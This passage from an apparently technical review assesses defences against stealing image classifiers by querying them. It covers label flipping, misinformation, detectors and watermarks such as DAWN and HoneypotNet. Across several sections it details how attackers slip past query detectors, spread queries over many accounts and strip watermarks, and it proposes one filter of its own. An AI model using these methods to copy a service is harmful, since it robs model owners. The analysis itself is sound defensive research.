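Cheng and colleagues state that MISLEADER reduces clone accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 42% to 47% when the classifier returns probabilities and by 8% to 14% when it returns only hard labels. These figures are percentage points, and the first range leaves out one of the three clone architectures. In the paper's table, the ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 clones lost 47, 42 and 35 points with probabilities, and 14, 8 and 12 points with hard labels. For the ResNet-18 clone, which is the one that lost the most, this was 53% of its accuracy with probabilities and 16% with hard labels.

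Hard labels took away most of the protection from MISLEADER and MeCo. Isolation and Induction had the sharpest drop, from 41 points of protection to 5 on CIFAR-100. Other defences were less affected. The ensemble of diverse models removed about 7 points in all four tests, and Adaptive Misinformation protected CIFAR-10 slightly better against attackers who saw only labels. D-ADD reduced clones to guessing in either format, because random labels for flagged queries carry no information.

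Even when a service returns probabilities, an attacker can discard them and keep only the top class, so results measured with probabilities can overstate protection. The higher of the two clone accuracies is the one that matters to the owner. Against Isolation and Induction on CIFAR-100, discarding the probabilities raises the clone's accuracy from 9.7% to 22.0%. Against MISLEADER, switching to the label-only method raises it from 15.3% to 55.8% with a twentieth of the queries.

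When a classifier already returns only labels, Guo and colleagues' four defences lower its accuracy for honest users by about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and the clone's accuracy by 5 to 9 points. On CIFAR-100, honest users lose 1.1 to 1.6 points and the clone loses 5 to 11. This is a much better trade-off than random flipping, which reduced accuracy more for honest users than for the clone, but it holds only when the attacker queries with photographs unlike those the classifier was trained on.

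MISLEADER appears to benefit honest users, raising accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to combining three models. An owner unconcerned about theft could do the same, so a fair measure of what honest users lose would compare MISLEADER with an undefended ensemble, which their tests do not include. Some honest users must also get a different label than before, since accuracy changed, and some of those labels may be newly wrong.

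Results for the same defence can differ a lot between experiments. Guo and colleagues found that Adaptive Misinformation lowered the accuracy of a KnockoffNets clone of a CIFAR-100 model by 27 points. For the same defence and attack, *D-ADD* reports that the clone was slightly more accurate with the defence (51.0%) than without it (49.3%). The target networks differ, and the training may too, so an owner can't assume that a published figure will apply to another model. For MeCo on CIFAR-10, *D-ADD* and Cheng and colleagues both report about 8 points of protection with hard labels, but with probabilities *D-ADD* reports 14 points and Cheng and colleagues report 36.

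Nearly all of these experiments fix the query budget, so they don't measure how many times more queries an attacker needs because of the defense. In one exception, Cheng and colleagues raised the attacker's budget from 2 million to 20 million queries on MNIST, with the classifier returning probabilities, and the clone's accuracy rose only from 11.8% to 14.1%. The attack they chose gained little from the extra queries, though another attack might gain more.

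### Attackers with honest-looking images

The *D-ADD* experiments test an attacker who has some images from the owner's distribution and spreads them evenly among unfamiliar ones, so that each window of queries looks more honest. The attacker has at most about a tenth as many of these honest-looking images as unfamiliar ones. The experiments try two numbers of honest-looking images on each data set, and the table shows clone accuracy for the larger. The last column is for a clone trained on the honest-looking images alone.

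| Data set | Honest-looking images | Mixture, no defence | Mixture, D-ADD | Honest-looking images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 98.7% | 10.8% | 91.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 81.0% | 13.7% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.4% | 27.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.7% | 14.0% | 33.2% |
| Flowers-17 | 500 | 85.9% | 12.4% | 51.8% |

*D-ADD* counts this as a success because, with the defence on, the mixture gives a worse clone than the honest-looking images alone. An attacker who knows this will leave out the unfamiliar images. An account that sends only honest-looking images should pass the detector, so the attacker can expect roughly the accuracies in the last column. On CIFAR-10 the defence then lowers the best clone's accuracy from 89.4% to about 70.5%, a loss of 19 points, compared with 62 points for the mixture. On MNIST the loss is only 7 points.

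Defenders reply that attackers rarely have such images, and *D-ADD* adds that anyone with enough of them could train a comparable model without stealing. But the attacker's images have no labels, and Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber's attacker needed only 10,000 returned labels for a good clone. Jiang and colleagues concede that AMAO is less effective against an attacker who holds the unlabelled training set, and suggest matching incoming queries against that set. Matching would miss new photographs of the same kind. Guo and colleagues accept that theft is generally inevitable when the attacker has a large enough budget and inputs close enough to the owner's.

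An attacker with a few honest-looking images can also exploit the window by mixing them with unfamiliar ones. *D-ADD* calculates the gain for an attacker who has *H* honest-looking images and knows that a window passes if it contains a certain percentage of them. If each honest-looking image lets *M* unfamiliar ones pass and the window is longer than *M*, the attacker gets true answers to (1 + *M*) × *H* queries. For example, if a window passes when half of it looks honest, *M* is 1, and 5,000 honest-looking images also get the attacker true labels for 5,000 unfamiliar ones.

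An attacker could also repeat the same honest-looking images to keep the window from looking suspicious. *D-ADD* argues that the service could notice an account's many nearly identical features, but the experiments don't test this. Repetition might even expose the defence. If the service draws a new random label each time, a flagged customer who sends one image three times will probably see the answer change, while an unflagged customer will not. AMAO avoids this by storing its false answers and returning the same one for similar images, which it recognises by a short code computed from each image's coarse pattern.

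Jiang and colleagues, who designed AMAO, also considered attackers who mix unfamiliar queries with ordinary ones. In their example, the detector is 80% accurate and the service flags a customer when more than 10% of queries look suspicious, so the attacker must keep unfamiliar queries below 12.5% of the total. They say this requires about ten times as many queries, though their figures give eight. They also assume that the detector never misjudges an honest query. If it were wrong on 20% of those too, about 20% of every honest customer's queries would look suspicious, and the service would flag all of these customers.

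### Several accounts and other adaptations

An attacker may evade a detector that scores each account by spreading queries across many accounts. D-ADD starts each new account with a window of training images, so the first few queries are likely to get true answers. If each account yielded 16 true answers before the service flagged it, an attacker would need about 3,100 accounts for 50,000 queries and 500,000 accounts for the 8 million that Sanyal and colleagues used. *D-ADD* acknowledges this weakness but argues that opening thousands of accounts costs money, that providers limit accounts by other means, and that a shorter window would leave each account fewer true answers. However, a shorter window also separates honest and attack queries less well. None of the experiments measure clone accuracy when an attacker uses many accounts.

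Jiang and colleagues simulated attackers who spread similar queries over several accounts. This defeated PRADA, an older detector that looks for unusual distances between one account's queries. They report that AMAO's detector kept its accuracy because it tests each query separately. But AMAO needs about 50 queries before its score for a customer is reliable. An attacker who sends 49 queries from each account could label 100,000 images with about 2,000 accounts, possibly before the service starts flipping its answers.

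Spreading queries over several accounts doesn't help an attacker against Adaptive Misinformation, the ensemble or the retrained models, because their answers depend only on the input. The attacker has to work out which answers are true. Kariyappa and Qureshi considered an attacker who trains only on confident answers, since the service answers truthfully when the model is sure. They argued that few of the attacker's queries would get confident answers, and that the owner can adjust the two models so that their confidence looks alike, but they tested neither claim. A hard-label service doesn't return confidence scores, so an attacker couldn't select answers this way.

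Kariyappa and Qureshi also accept that an attacker with unlimited queries could copy the whole system, including its false answers. The copy would be useful because it would answer familiar inputs correctly. To prevent this, they again rely on the effort needed to find inputs that pass the test, which falls as the attacker's images become more like those of honest users.

Jiang and colleagues tested AMAO against D-DAE, an attack that detects which kind of defence has altered the answers and then uses a generative model to restore the originals. D-DAE weakened AMAO and the other defences tested, but AMAO still lowered clone accuracy the most. The attackers in that test started from unfamiliar photographs or a small seed set of real ones, so restoring answers was their only way to get more true labels. An attacker with many honest-looking images would have received true labels from the start.

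## Experiments that plant wrong answers as a watermark

A watermark leaves the clone usable, unlike label flipping and misinformation, which owners use to spoil it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, and *Let Them Steal* (2026) both note that watermarks don't stop theft, so in return for the accuracy honest users lose, the owner gets only evidence of the theft.

### How DAWN chooses which answers to falsify

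In older watermarks, the owner trains the model itself to mislabel a secret set of inputs. An attacker who builds a clone from the service's answers is unlikely to send those inputs, so the clone doesn't learn the mark. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, instead mislabel a few of the inputs that customers send, so an attacker's own queries carry the mark into the clone:

1. The service feeds the input and a secret key into HMAC-SHA-256, a standard function whose 256 output bits look random to anyone without the key.
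2. It reads the first 128 bits as a number and falsifies the answer if the number is below *r* × 2¹²⁸, where *r* is the share of answers the owner wants to alter.
3. It uses the other 128 bits to shuffle the model's highest class probabilities, so that a wrong class comes out on top. A hard-label service returns that class.
4. It adds the input and its false label to a list for that customer.

The key never changes, so the same input always gets the same answer, and an attacker can't expose a planted error by asking twice. Sending a slightly altered copy could expose it, because a tiny change to the input makes the function output completely different bits. Szyller and colleagues suggest applying the function to a coarse summary of the image, taken from the middle layers of the model. In a test on 10,000 MNIST images with ten altered versions of each, about 85% or more of the planted errors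 survived when the alterations were small. Their model-stealing experiments did not use these summaries.

DAWN makes no attempt to separate attackers from honest users, so every customer gets false answers at the rate *r*.

### Testing a suspect model

To test a suspect model, a trusted judge sends it the inputs on a customer's list and counts how often it returns the planted label. Suppose an attacker sent 20,000 queries to a ten-class service that mislabels 0.5% of them. The list then holds 100 planted errors, and the suspect model returns the planted label on 60. If an innocent model matches each planted label with probability one in ten, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 60 matches is

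C(100, 60) × 0.1⁶⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴

An innocent model would match about 10 of the 100 labels, give or take 3. The chance that it would match 60 or more is 2.2 × 10⁻³⁴. If the owner has a million customers and tests every customer's list, the chance of a false match is at most a million times higher, or 2.2 × 10⁻²⁸.

This calculation assumes that an innocent model picks one of the ten classes at random for each input. But if the planted label is a random wrong class for an ordinary photograph, an accurate innocent model usually returns the true class, so it matches the planted label much less often than one time in ten. The test is then less likely to flag an innocent model than the calculation suggests.

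Plausible false labels can make an innocent model look stolen. An owner who wants to spare honest users might plant errors only on borderline images, using the second most likely class as the false label, but independent models often make the same mistake. If an innocent model matches 30% of these labels on average, the chance that it matches 60 or more out of 100 is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If it matches half on average, the chance is 2.8%. The errors that harm honest users least are therefore the weakest evidence of theft. DAWN shuffles only the most probable classes, which makes its false labels more plausible than random ones. An owner could measure the match rate on independently trained models instead of assuming it.

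### What the evidence costs honest users

Szyller and colleagues required the chance of a false match to stay below 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, after testing the lists of a million customers. If half the labels must agree for a match, this takes 109 planted errors for ten classes, 47 for 43 classes and 27 for 256 classes. They calculated the share of answers to alter by dividing these numbers by the number of queries that known attacks use.

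The experiments tested two attacks. The label-only attack, from the paper that introduced the PRADA detector, starts with a few real images and generates the rest. KnockoffNets sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs and used the returned probabilities. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs, and Caltech256 contains photographs of objects. The table gives accuracy losses calculated from the share of answers altered and the model's accuracy.

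| Target | Attack | Queries | Altered-answer rate | Benign accuracy lost | Clone accuracy, without → with DAWN | Planted labels the clone returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Labels | 25,600 | 0.426% | 0.42 points | 95.0% → 78.9% | 100% |
| GTSRB, small network | Labels | 25,520 | 0.184% | 0.17 points | 61.0% → 61.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Labels | 160,000 | 0.068% | 0.06 points | 60.0% → 61.0% | 71.2% |
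| GTSRB, large network | Probabilities | 100,000 | 0.047% | 0.05 points | 97.4% → 97.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | Probabilities | 100,000 | 0.109% | 0.10 points | 88.3% → 88.4% | 100% |
| Caltech256, large network | Probabilities | 100,000 | 0.027% | 0.02 points | 72.7% → 72.0% | 93.5% |

Every clone passed the watermark test. For the large traffic-sign network, the paper's removal experiments give a match rate of 72.5% instead of 100%, which is still above the threshold. In five of the six cases, the planted errors changed clone accuracy by less than one point. The MNIST clone lost 16 points, but Szyller and colleagues found that, with planted errors, a network needed about ten times as many passes over the MNIST data to learn. An attacker who trained for longer might recover some of the lost accuracy.

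These low rates depend on attackers needing tens of thousands of queries. The owner needs the same number of planted errors however many queries the attacker sends, so fewer queries mean a higher error rate. The label-only attacker described earlier, who had images from the owner's own collection, needed only 10,000 queries for a good CIFAR-10 clone. To plant 109 errors in those answers, the owner would have to falsify 1.1% of answers to honest users as well. For that attacker's weaker 1,000-query clone, the rate would be 10.9%.

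An owner who accepts weaker evidence can plant fewer errors. If the owner suspects only one customer and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of coincidence, 24 planted errors are enough for a classifier with ten classes. With two classes, the same assumption gives an innocent model a one-in-two chance of matching each planted label, so the owner must require a suspect model to match more than half of them. At a threshold of 70%, meeting Szyller and colleagues' standard would take about 670 planted errors, or 2.6% of the answers to 25,600 queries.

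### Removing the mark

Szyller and colleagues tested whether an attacker could avoid learning the planted errors. They gave the attacker the owner's entire training set, correctly labelled except for 250 planted errors. The attacker could use dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both discourage a network from memorising odd examples.

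With a small CIFAR-10 network, dropout cut the share of planted labels the clone returned from 92% to 25% and lowered the clone's accuracy only from 79% to 77%. With larger CIFAR-10 networks, the clones still returned at least 97% of the planted labels under either method. Szyller and colleagues argue that attackers seldom have the labelled test data they would need to tune these methods. But an attacker could set aside some of the service's own answers for this, since more than 99% of them are true.

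Szyller and colleagues suggest that the owner could respond by lowering the threshold to 20%. This works well with 256 classes but poorly with ten. A clone that returned 25% of 109 planted labels would match about 27. An innocent model with a one-in-ten chance of matching each label would match that many about 7 times in a million. That is strong evidence against a single suspected customer, but an owner who tests a million lists would expect about seven to match by coincidence.

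An attacker can also remove the mark after training, either by pruning the clone, which sets some of its weights to zero, or by using it to label new images and training a second clone on them. The first clone has memorised the planted errors as isolated exceptions, so it labels other images normally. Training the second clone takes more images but no more queries to the service. The table gives results for the large networks, all stolen using output probabilities.

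| Removal method | Target | Clone accuracy, before → after | Planted labels returned, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune 50% of weights | GTSRB | 97.7% → 97.4% | 72.5% → 33.3% |
| Prune 50% of weights | CIFAR-10 | 88.4% → 86.5% | 100% → 81.2% |
| Prune 75% of weights | CIFAR-10 | 88.4% → 36.7% | 100% → 7.9% |
| Train a second clone | GTSRB | 97.7% → 97.3% | 72.5% → 17.6% |
| Train a second clone | CIFAR-10 | 88.4% → 84.9% | 100% → 11.9% |
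| Train a second clone | Caltech256 | 72.0% → 71.0% | 93.5% → 9.7% |

Szyller and colleagues conclude that pruning removes the watermark only by ruining the clone's accuracy. This holds for CIFAR-10, but the pruned traffic-sign clone lost 0.3 points of accuracy and still fell below the 50% match with the planted labels needed to identify it as stolen. A lower threshold would have identified it, because a model with 43 classes that wasn't stolen would match a third of the 47 planted labels about 6 times in 10¹⁵.

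Training a second clone is a more serious problem. Szyller and colleagues accept that DAWN can't protect a model from an attacker with unlimited natural images. Attackers with few images lose much more accuracy when they remove the mark this way. In the label-only attacks, the second clone's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 49.1% on MNIST and from 45.7% to 37.8% on CIFAR-10.

An attacker could try to find the planted errors and discard them before training. Szyller and colleagues tested a method that groups training images by how strongly they activate the neurons in the clone's last hidden layer. The method flagged 27% of the planted errors and 26% of the correctly labelled images, so it did no better than random discarding. Random discarding can work, but the attacker has to throw away more than half the answers to get below a 50% threshold, and then needs twice as many queries to keep the same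 amount of training data. At the 2018 prices, doubling a 100,000-query attack would cost an extra $100 to $1,000.

A filter that Szyller and colleagues didn't test might take fewer queries. The attacker trains a clone on half the answers, discards every answer in the other half that differs from the clone's prediction, then repeats this with the halves swapped. If the clone agrees with the service on 88% of inputs, this discards nearly every planted error and about 12% of the true labels. Replacing the lost labels takes about 14% more queries, although the discarded images would mostly be difficult ones, which improve a clone more than average.

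An attacker who splits queries among accounts gets the same answers, so the clone still learns the whole mark, but each account's list of planted errors is shorter. Spreading 100,000 CIFAR-10 queries over 35 accounts leaves about three errors on each list. An owner who suspects all 35 accounts can combine their lists. To get the same evidence against each account separately, the owner must alter 35 times as many answers. Szyller and colleagues point out that the share of altered answers would still be below 1% for Caltech256. By the same calculation, it would be 3.8% for the large CIFAR-10 network and 15% for MNIST.

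The attacker could also recognise the judge's queries by comparing them with the inputs it used to steal the model, and answer those differently. The judge can add noise to the test images to prevent an exact match. At a moderate noise level, every clone still returned more than half the planted labels, though two exceeded half by less than two percentage points. The attacker could instead look for the closest stored image, but this took over seven seconds per query among 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

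### Marks placed outside honest traffic

Planting errors only on inputs that honest users never send would cause those users no loss, but attackers who send honest-looking inputs would not see the errors. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested this on classifiers that represent each input as a very long vector, and on ordinary neural networks. The owners marked their models with out-of-distribution inputs, and the attackers trained new models on hard labels for in-distribution inputs. The clones agreed closely with the originals, but on all four data sets they matched the 50 secret labels no better than chance and failed every ownership test.

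In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) try to overcome this by training the owner's model to use the same internal features for marked and ordinary inputs. A clone that copies the ordinary behaviour should then pick up the marked behaviour. They report 95% confidence in ownership from fewer than 100 queries to the clone, with an average accuracy loss below 0.81 points. That loss is larger than in any of the six DAWN experiments, and the confidence is much lower.

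Training a mark into the model may harm users in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Reliable Model Watermarking* reports that such marks, even ones made from random false labels, create shortcuts in the model that make it easier to fool with adversarial examples. DAWN avoids this problem because it changes only the model's answers.

HoneypotNet aims to plant a mark that appears only when the owner triggers it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, replace the model's final layer with a "honeypot" layer and train it in a repeated cycle:

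1. Train a simulated clone on the honeypot layer's answers to 5,000 unrelated photographs.
2. Search for a small patch of pixels that makes the simulated clone assign any image to one chosen class.
3. Adjust the honeypot layer so that it responds to the patch in the same way but otherwise answers like the original model.

To test a suspect model, the owner adds the patch to images from other classes and counts how many the model assigns to the chosen class. Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest treating a share above 10% as evidence of theft. They tested one label-only attack, Black-Box Dissector, with 30,000 queries.

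| Data set | Clone accuracy, without → with HoneypotNet | Patched images assigned to the chosen class, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6% → 75.0% | 0.4% → 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0% → 38.8% | 0.4% → 79.9% |
| CUBS200 (bird species) | 33.0% → 30.5% | 0.2% → 92.6% |
| Caltech256 | 50.5% → 48.0% | 0.1% → 78.9% |

The mark survived the removal methods tested on a CIFAR-10 clone trained on probabilities. One of them, which used 500 or 1,000 clean images to find and prune suspicious neurons, left the patch almost as effective as before.

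How much honest users lose is less clear. Wang, Gu and colleagues infer from the clones' accuracy that the defence doesn't harm the service, but clone accuracy doesn't measure what honest users receive. They plot the defended service's accuracy only for CIFAR-10 and don't report how often the defence changes an answer. A clone trained on labels alone can learn the watermark only from labels that the honeypot layer changed, so the layer must have changed some answers to the attacker's ImageNet photographs. Honest users who sent similar photographs would get the same changed answers.

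Other studies disagree about how well watermarks resist removal. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that reduced the success rate of existing watermarks by at least 88.79%, and proposes a mark built from a whole artificial class instead of individual images. *DeepTracer* (2025) reports that its own mark survives pruning and further training as long as the clone remains usable. An owner has little reason to expect a mark that survived earlier attacks to survive new ones.

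### A watermark that proves nothing

Wang, Wu and Huang (2024), in *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking*, use "watermark" for a method that works more like misinformation and has no ownership test. A small network generates a random pattern for each query, and the service adds the pattern to the image before classifying it. Wang and colleagues train the model and the pattern generator together so that answers to familiar images stay correct while answers to unfamiliar images change as much as possible.

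They tested it against the label-only attack of Sanyal and colleagues, with 8 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 10 million for CIFAR-100. The clones were ResNet-18 networks.

| Data set | Benign accuracy, without → with the defence | Clone accuracy from labels | Clone accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% → 94.3% | 84.7% → 73.9% | 87.4% → 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7% → 75.8% | 72.6% → 55.4% | 58.7% → 24.0% |

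Honest users lose less than one point of accuracy, while a clone trained only on labels loses 11 to 17 points. As with the retrained models in the previous section, the defense protects much less when the attacker receives only labels. An adaptive attacker who received probabilities trained ten models to imitate the pattern generator, which raised the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy from 46.6% to 52.7%.

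Wang, Wu and Huang also tested images that differ from the training data, as an honest user's might. They sent a CIFAR-10 model images from CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet ones, and reported only a slight effect on accuracy. An attacker who sends such images should also get mostly true labels.

### False accusations and honest customers

The 2⁻⁶⁴ in DAWN's test is the chance that an unrelated model matches a list by luck, and it doesn't account for an owner who cheats. Szyller and colleagues note that an owner with access to someone else's model can find inputs on which the two models disagree and present the other model's answers as a watermark. To prevent this, they require owners to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their model, and later of each customer's list, on a time-stamped public record. The accused can rebut the charge by showing they published their own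 model's fingerprint first.

This procedure could lead to a false accusation against an innocent developer. The judge confirms the dates, the matches and the owner's disagreement with each planted label, but the procedure doesn't have the judge recompute the keyed function to check that it selected those inputs. A dishonest owner could query a rival's public service, collect 100 inputs on which the two models disagree, and register them as the list of an invented customer. A rival that never published a fingerprint, or published one after the owner did, would have no defence under these rules. Requiring the owner to commit to the secret key in advance would make such a list much harder to assemble.

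HoneypotNet carries a different risk, because its patch can fool models that never saw the service's answers. When Wang, Gu and colleagues made the patch larger than 6 × 6 pixels on CIFAR-10, the original model, without the honeypot layer, also began assigning patched images to the chosen class. An innocent rival's model, trained on similar photographs, might do the same. The control clones assigned at most 2% of patched images to that class, but a fair test would also need independently trained models. Wang, Gu and colleagues also suggest that owners could use the patch to disrupt a stolen model, which makes a false match more serious because the people using the model would get wrong answers too.

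A match also doesn't show who trained the clone. Suppose an honest customer publishes photographs with the service's labels, and a stranger trains a model on them. The stranger's model would return the planted errors, and the list would point to the customer.

Most honest customers will never face an accusation, but they still receive the planted errors. At the 0.109% rate for the large CIFAR-10 network, a service that answers 10 million honest queries returns about 10,900 planted errors. Unlike labels flipped near the decision boundary, these can fall on the clearest cases, where customers have the least reason to doubt them. If the owner uses the coarse image summary, even a second photograph of the same object will probably get the same false label. The owner can't warn these customers without revealing the mark.

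## How far laboratory figures hold for real services

Most of the experiments measure honest users' losses on photographs held out from the dataset used to train the model, and attackers' gains with a few published methods. Real customers send other kinds of pictures, and attackers can use better methods. Both differences tend to make a defence look better in the laboratory than it would be in use.

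### Honest traffic and test images

Accuracy on held-out images from the training collection is a poor guide to accuracy on pictures taken elsewhere. For example, Oliynyk and colleagues' *Attackers Can Do Better* reports, for another purpose, a clone that classified 89.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 71.0% of images from CINIC-10. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes but takes most of its pictures from ImageNet, and the clone had trained on other CINIC-10 images. Honest customers whose photographs resemble CINIC-10 therefore probably get worse answers than those whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10, even without a defence.

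A detector of unfamiliar inputs would add to that loss. A detector set to flag 3% of test images may flag a different share of real traffic. Suppose it flags 20% of the pictures from a customer with a new camera, and the service answers those with random labels from ten classes. If the model would have been right on 80% of the flagged pictures, this customer loses about 14 points of accuracy by the false-alarm formula. If the customer sends 1% of all queries, that loss lowers benign accuracy for the whole service by only 0.14 points.

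Few tests of these defences measure how often they flag honest but unusual inputs. Wang, Wu and Huang did test such inputs, using CINIC-10 images, but they measured the effect on accuracy, not the number of false alarms, and some of those images come from CIFAR-10 itself.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, counted false alarms for three detectors that watch the queries sent to a language model. They set each detector's threshold on 16 batches of 50 honest queries, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and then tested it on four more batches. PRADA flagged one of the four, and MMD and SEAT flagged none. Four batches are too few to show whether the detectors met the 5% target. A detector with a true rate of 5% would flag at least one of the four about 19% of the time, and a detector that flagged half of all honest batches would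 still flag none of the four about 6% of the time.

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a monitor should not treat inputs from the service's own subject area as suspicious, because this would harm paying clients. The subject area can also change. A shop's classifier has to handle new products every season, so the owner has to recheck a threshold set at launch against recent queries, some of which may come from attackers.

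### Who gets the wrong answers

Benign accuracy counts every query equally, so it can hide heavy losses in a small group. Suppose a service sorts 100,000 photographs of skin marks into "harmless" and "suspicious", and 1,000 of them show a cancer. Without a defence, it finds 900 of these. A defence that changes low-confidence answers may affect the cancers most, because the owner had few examples of them to train on. If it changes 300 of the 900 correct answers to "harmless", benign accuracy falls by 0.3 points, but the service finds 60% of the cancers instead of 90%.

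Borderline cases are another such group. In the earlier example of flipping near the decision boundary, the service altered 1.2% of all answers but 30% of those inside the protected zone. A charity that uses the same service to help people who only just qualify for a loan might have half its cases in the zone. It would get an altered answer 15% of the time, while a customer with only clear-cut cases would never get one.

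An owner who wants to know the harm has to weigh each error by its cost:

harm = Σ (group's share of traffic) × (share of its answers the defence turns from right to wrong) × (cost of one such error)

The sum covers all groups of users. A wrong label in a holiday album does almost no harm. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as sending a healthy person to an unnecessary appointment, the 300 missed cancers do as much harm as 30,000 false alarms. Oliynyk and colleagues consider altering labels unfeasible where safety or service quality is critical.

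The owner could limit the damage to the users with the most to lose by changing only "harmless" answers to "suspicious", never the reverse. But then every "harmless" answer is the model's original label, and an attacker who works this out can trust all of them.

### What decides a clone's quality

The defence experiments usually test only one type of attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues varied the attacker, training clones in 180 configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels. The table shows results for one target, which was 93.6% accurate. The clones were ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

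| Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the owner's collection (CIFAR-10) | 82.3% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| From a related collection (CINIC-10) | 71.3% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| From an image generator | 66.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

An attacker with 1,000 pictures from the owner's collection made a better clone than an attacker with 45,000 generated pictures. An experiment that gives the attacker only images from outside that collection therefore leaves out one of the largest advantages an attacker could have.

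Pretrained weights help most when queries are scarce, and anyone can download ImageNet weights for free. SimpleNet, a smaller network that started from random weights, reached 50.4% after 1,000 queries with the owner's images, 79.6% after 10,000 and 85.2% after 20,000. The ResNet-18 clone reached 82.3% after 1,000, so SimpleNet needed more than ten times as many queries to match it. The networks also differ in design, so the starting weights may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the gap is far larger than the effect of random flipping at a 10% rate, which less than doubles the queries needed in the calculations for linear classifiers.

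Attackers can also choose better queries through active learning, using the current clone to help pick the next images to send. With 10,000 generated images, this raised the clone's accuracy from 73.7% to 78.5%, higher than that of a clone that used all 45,000 images without active learning.

The CIFAR-10 clone described at the start copied few of its target's mistakes. Results were similar for the other two targets, where clones with the same architecture as the target and 45,000 of the owner's images matched 95% and 98% of the correct predictions but only 44% and 51% of the wrong ones. A more accurate target is therefore easier to copy faithfully. Clones may also copy few of the altered answers that look like isolated mistakes. But these figures are for test images the clones had never queried, so they don't show what a clone learns from false labels in its own training data.

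Oliynyk and colleagues also tested two defences, set to change about 1% of labels. One adds noise to the input before the model classifies it. The other, a region-based classifier, returns the most common label among points near the input. In most cases the clone lost no more than 1% of its accuracy, about as much as honest users could lose. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that no current defence of this kind stops an attacker who sees only labels. Unlike D-ADD, neither defence singles out suspicious queries, so the result doesn't cover that approach.

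### Copying without any photographs

Many of the defences were tested against attackers who have no real images and who usually train an image generator from scratch while querying the service. Newer attacks of this type are stronger, and an attacker can now use a generator somebody else has built instead of training one.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024, *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*) and Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025, *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*) trained their own generators. Oliynyk and colleagues and Shi and colleagues used ready-made generators that turn text into images. In all of these attacks, the attacker receives only labels from the classifier. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

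| Attack | Generator | Queries | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Trained during the attack | 30,000 | 43.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Trained during the attack | 2 million | about 75% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Trained during the attack | 10 million | 85.2% |
| Oliynyk and colleagues, with active learning | Ready-made | 10,000 | 78.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Ready-made | 5,000 | 81.5% |
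| Shi and colleagues | Ready-made | 200,000 | 87.9% |

At the 2018 prices that Lee and colleagues quoted, 5,000 queries would cost $5 to $50, and 10 million would cost $10,000 to $100,000. When Shi and colleagues gave older attacks 5,000 queries, the clones were 10% to 13% accurate, hardly better than guessing among ten classes. A defence can't make such clones much worse, so a test with a small budget and an old attack reveals little about the defence.

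Shi and colleagues' clone got most of its accuracy from generated images, and 200,000 queries added only about 7 points. Altered answers can take away no more than that, because an attacker who distrusts them can keep the clone they had before querying. On CIFAR-100 the queries added about 15 points, so a defence has more to protect there.

Nguyen and colleagues address the unstable accuracy of clones in older attacks. The image generator keeps changing, so the clone trains on different kinds of images from round to round. In one run of DisGUIDE, an earlier label-only attack, the clone was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real images can't tell which is the better point to stop. In the newer attack, the generator is trained to find images on which two clones disagree, since at least one must then differ from the service. In each round,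 the attack adapts a copy of the generator for two steps, moves the original part of the way towards the copy, and then makes its queries with the copy. This makes the images change more slowly and the clone's accuracy steadier. A defence tested once against an unsteady attack may look successful partly because of when the attack stopped.

Some attacks target the decision boundary, where a defence may be flipping labels. Pei and colleagues train their generator to make varied images that the clone can't confidently classify. When the clone and the service give an image the same label, they also flip and rotate the image and reuse the label, which requires no extra queries. Without the part of the training that pulls images towards the clone's boundary, the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 43.8% to 41.9%. An attacker who suspected label flipping near the boundary could therefore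 drop that part and lose little accuracy. However, the service in this test had no defence, and the clone was poor even at 43.8%.

*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changes generated images step by step to make the clone's predictions as uncertain as possible, with no limit on how much an image can change. The target had been adversarially trained, a defence that lowered clone accuracy in the AMAO tests. The clone still reached 77.9% on CIFAR-10, 4.7 points below the target, and copied much of the target's resistance to adversarial examples. When Pei and colleagues ran the same method with a million queries, the clone reached 34.8%. Differences in the target and the number of queries may explain the gap, but a single result for one attack establishes little.

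Detectors may do well against generators trained during the attack, because the images these generators produce look odd. Pei and colleagues concede that their images and those of earlier methods have no recognisable meaning. Pictures made from a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" are harder to detect because they belong to the service's subject area. By Oliynyk and colleagues' argument, a monitor would let them through and the service would return true labels.

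### Altered answers from language models

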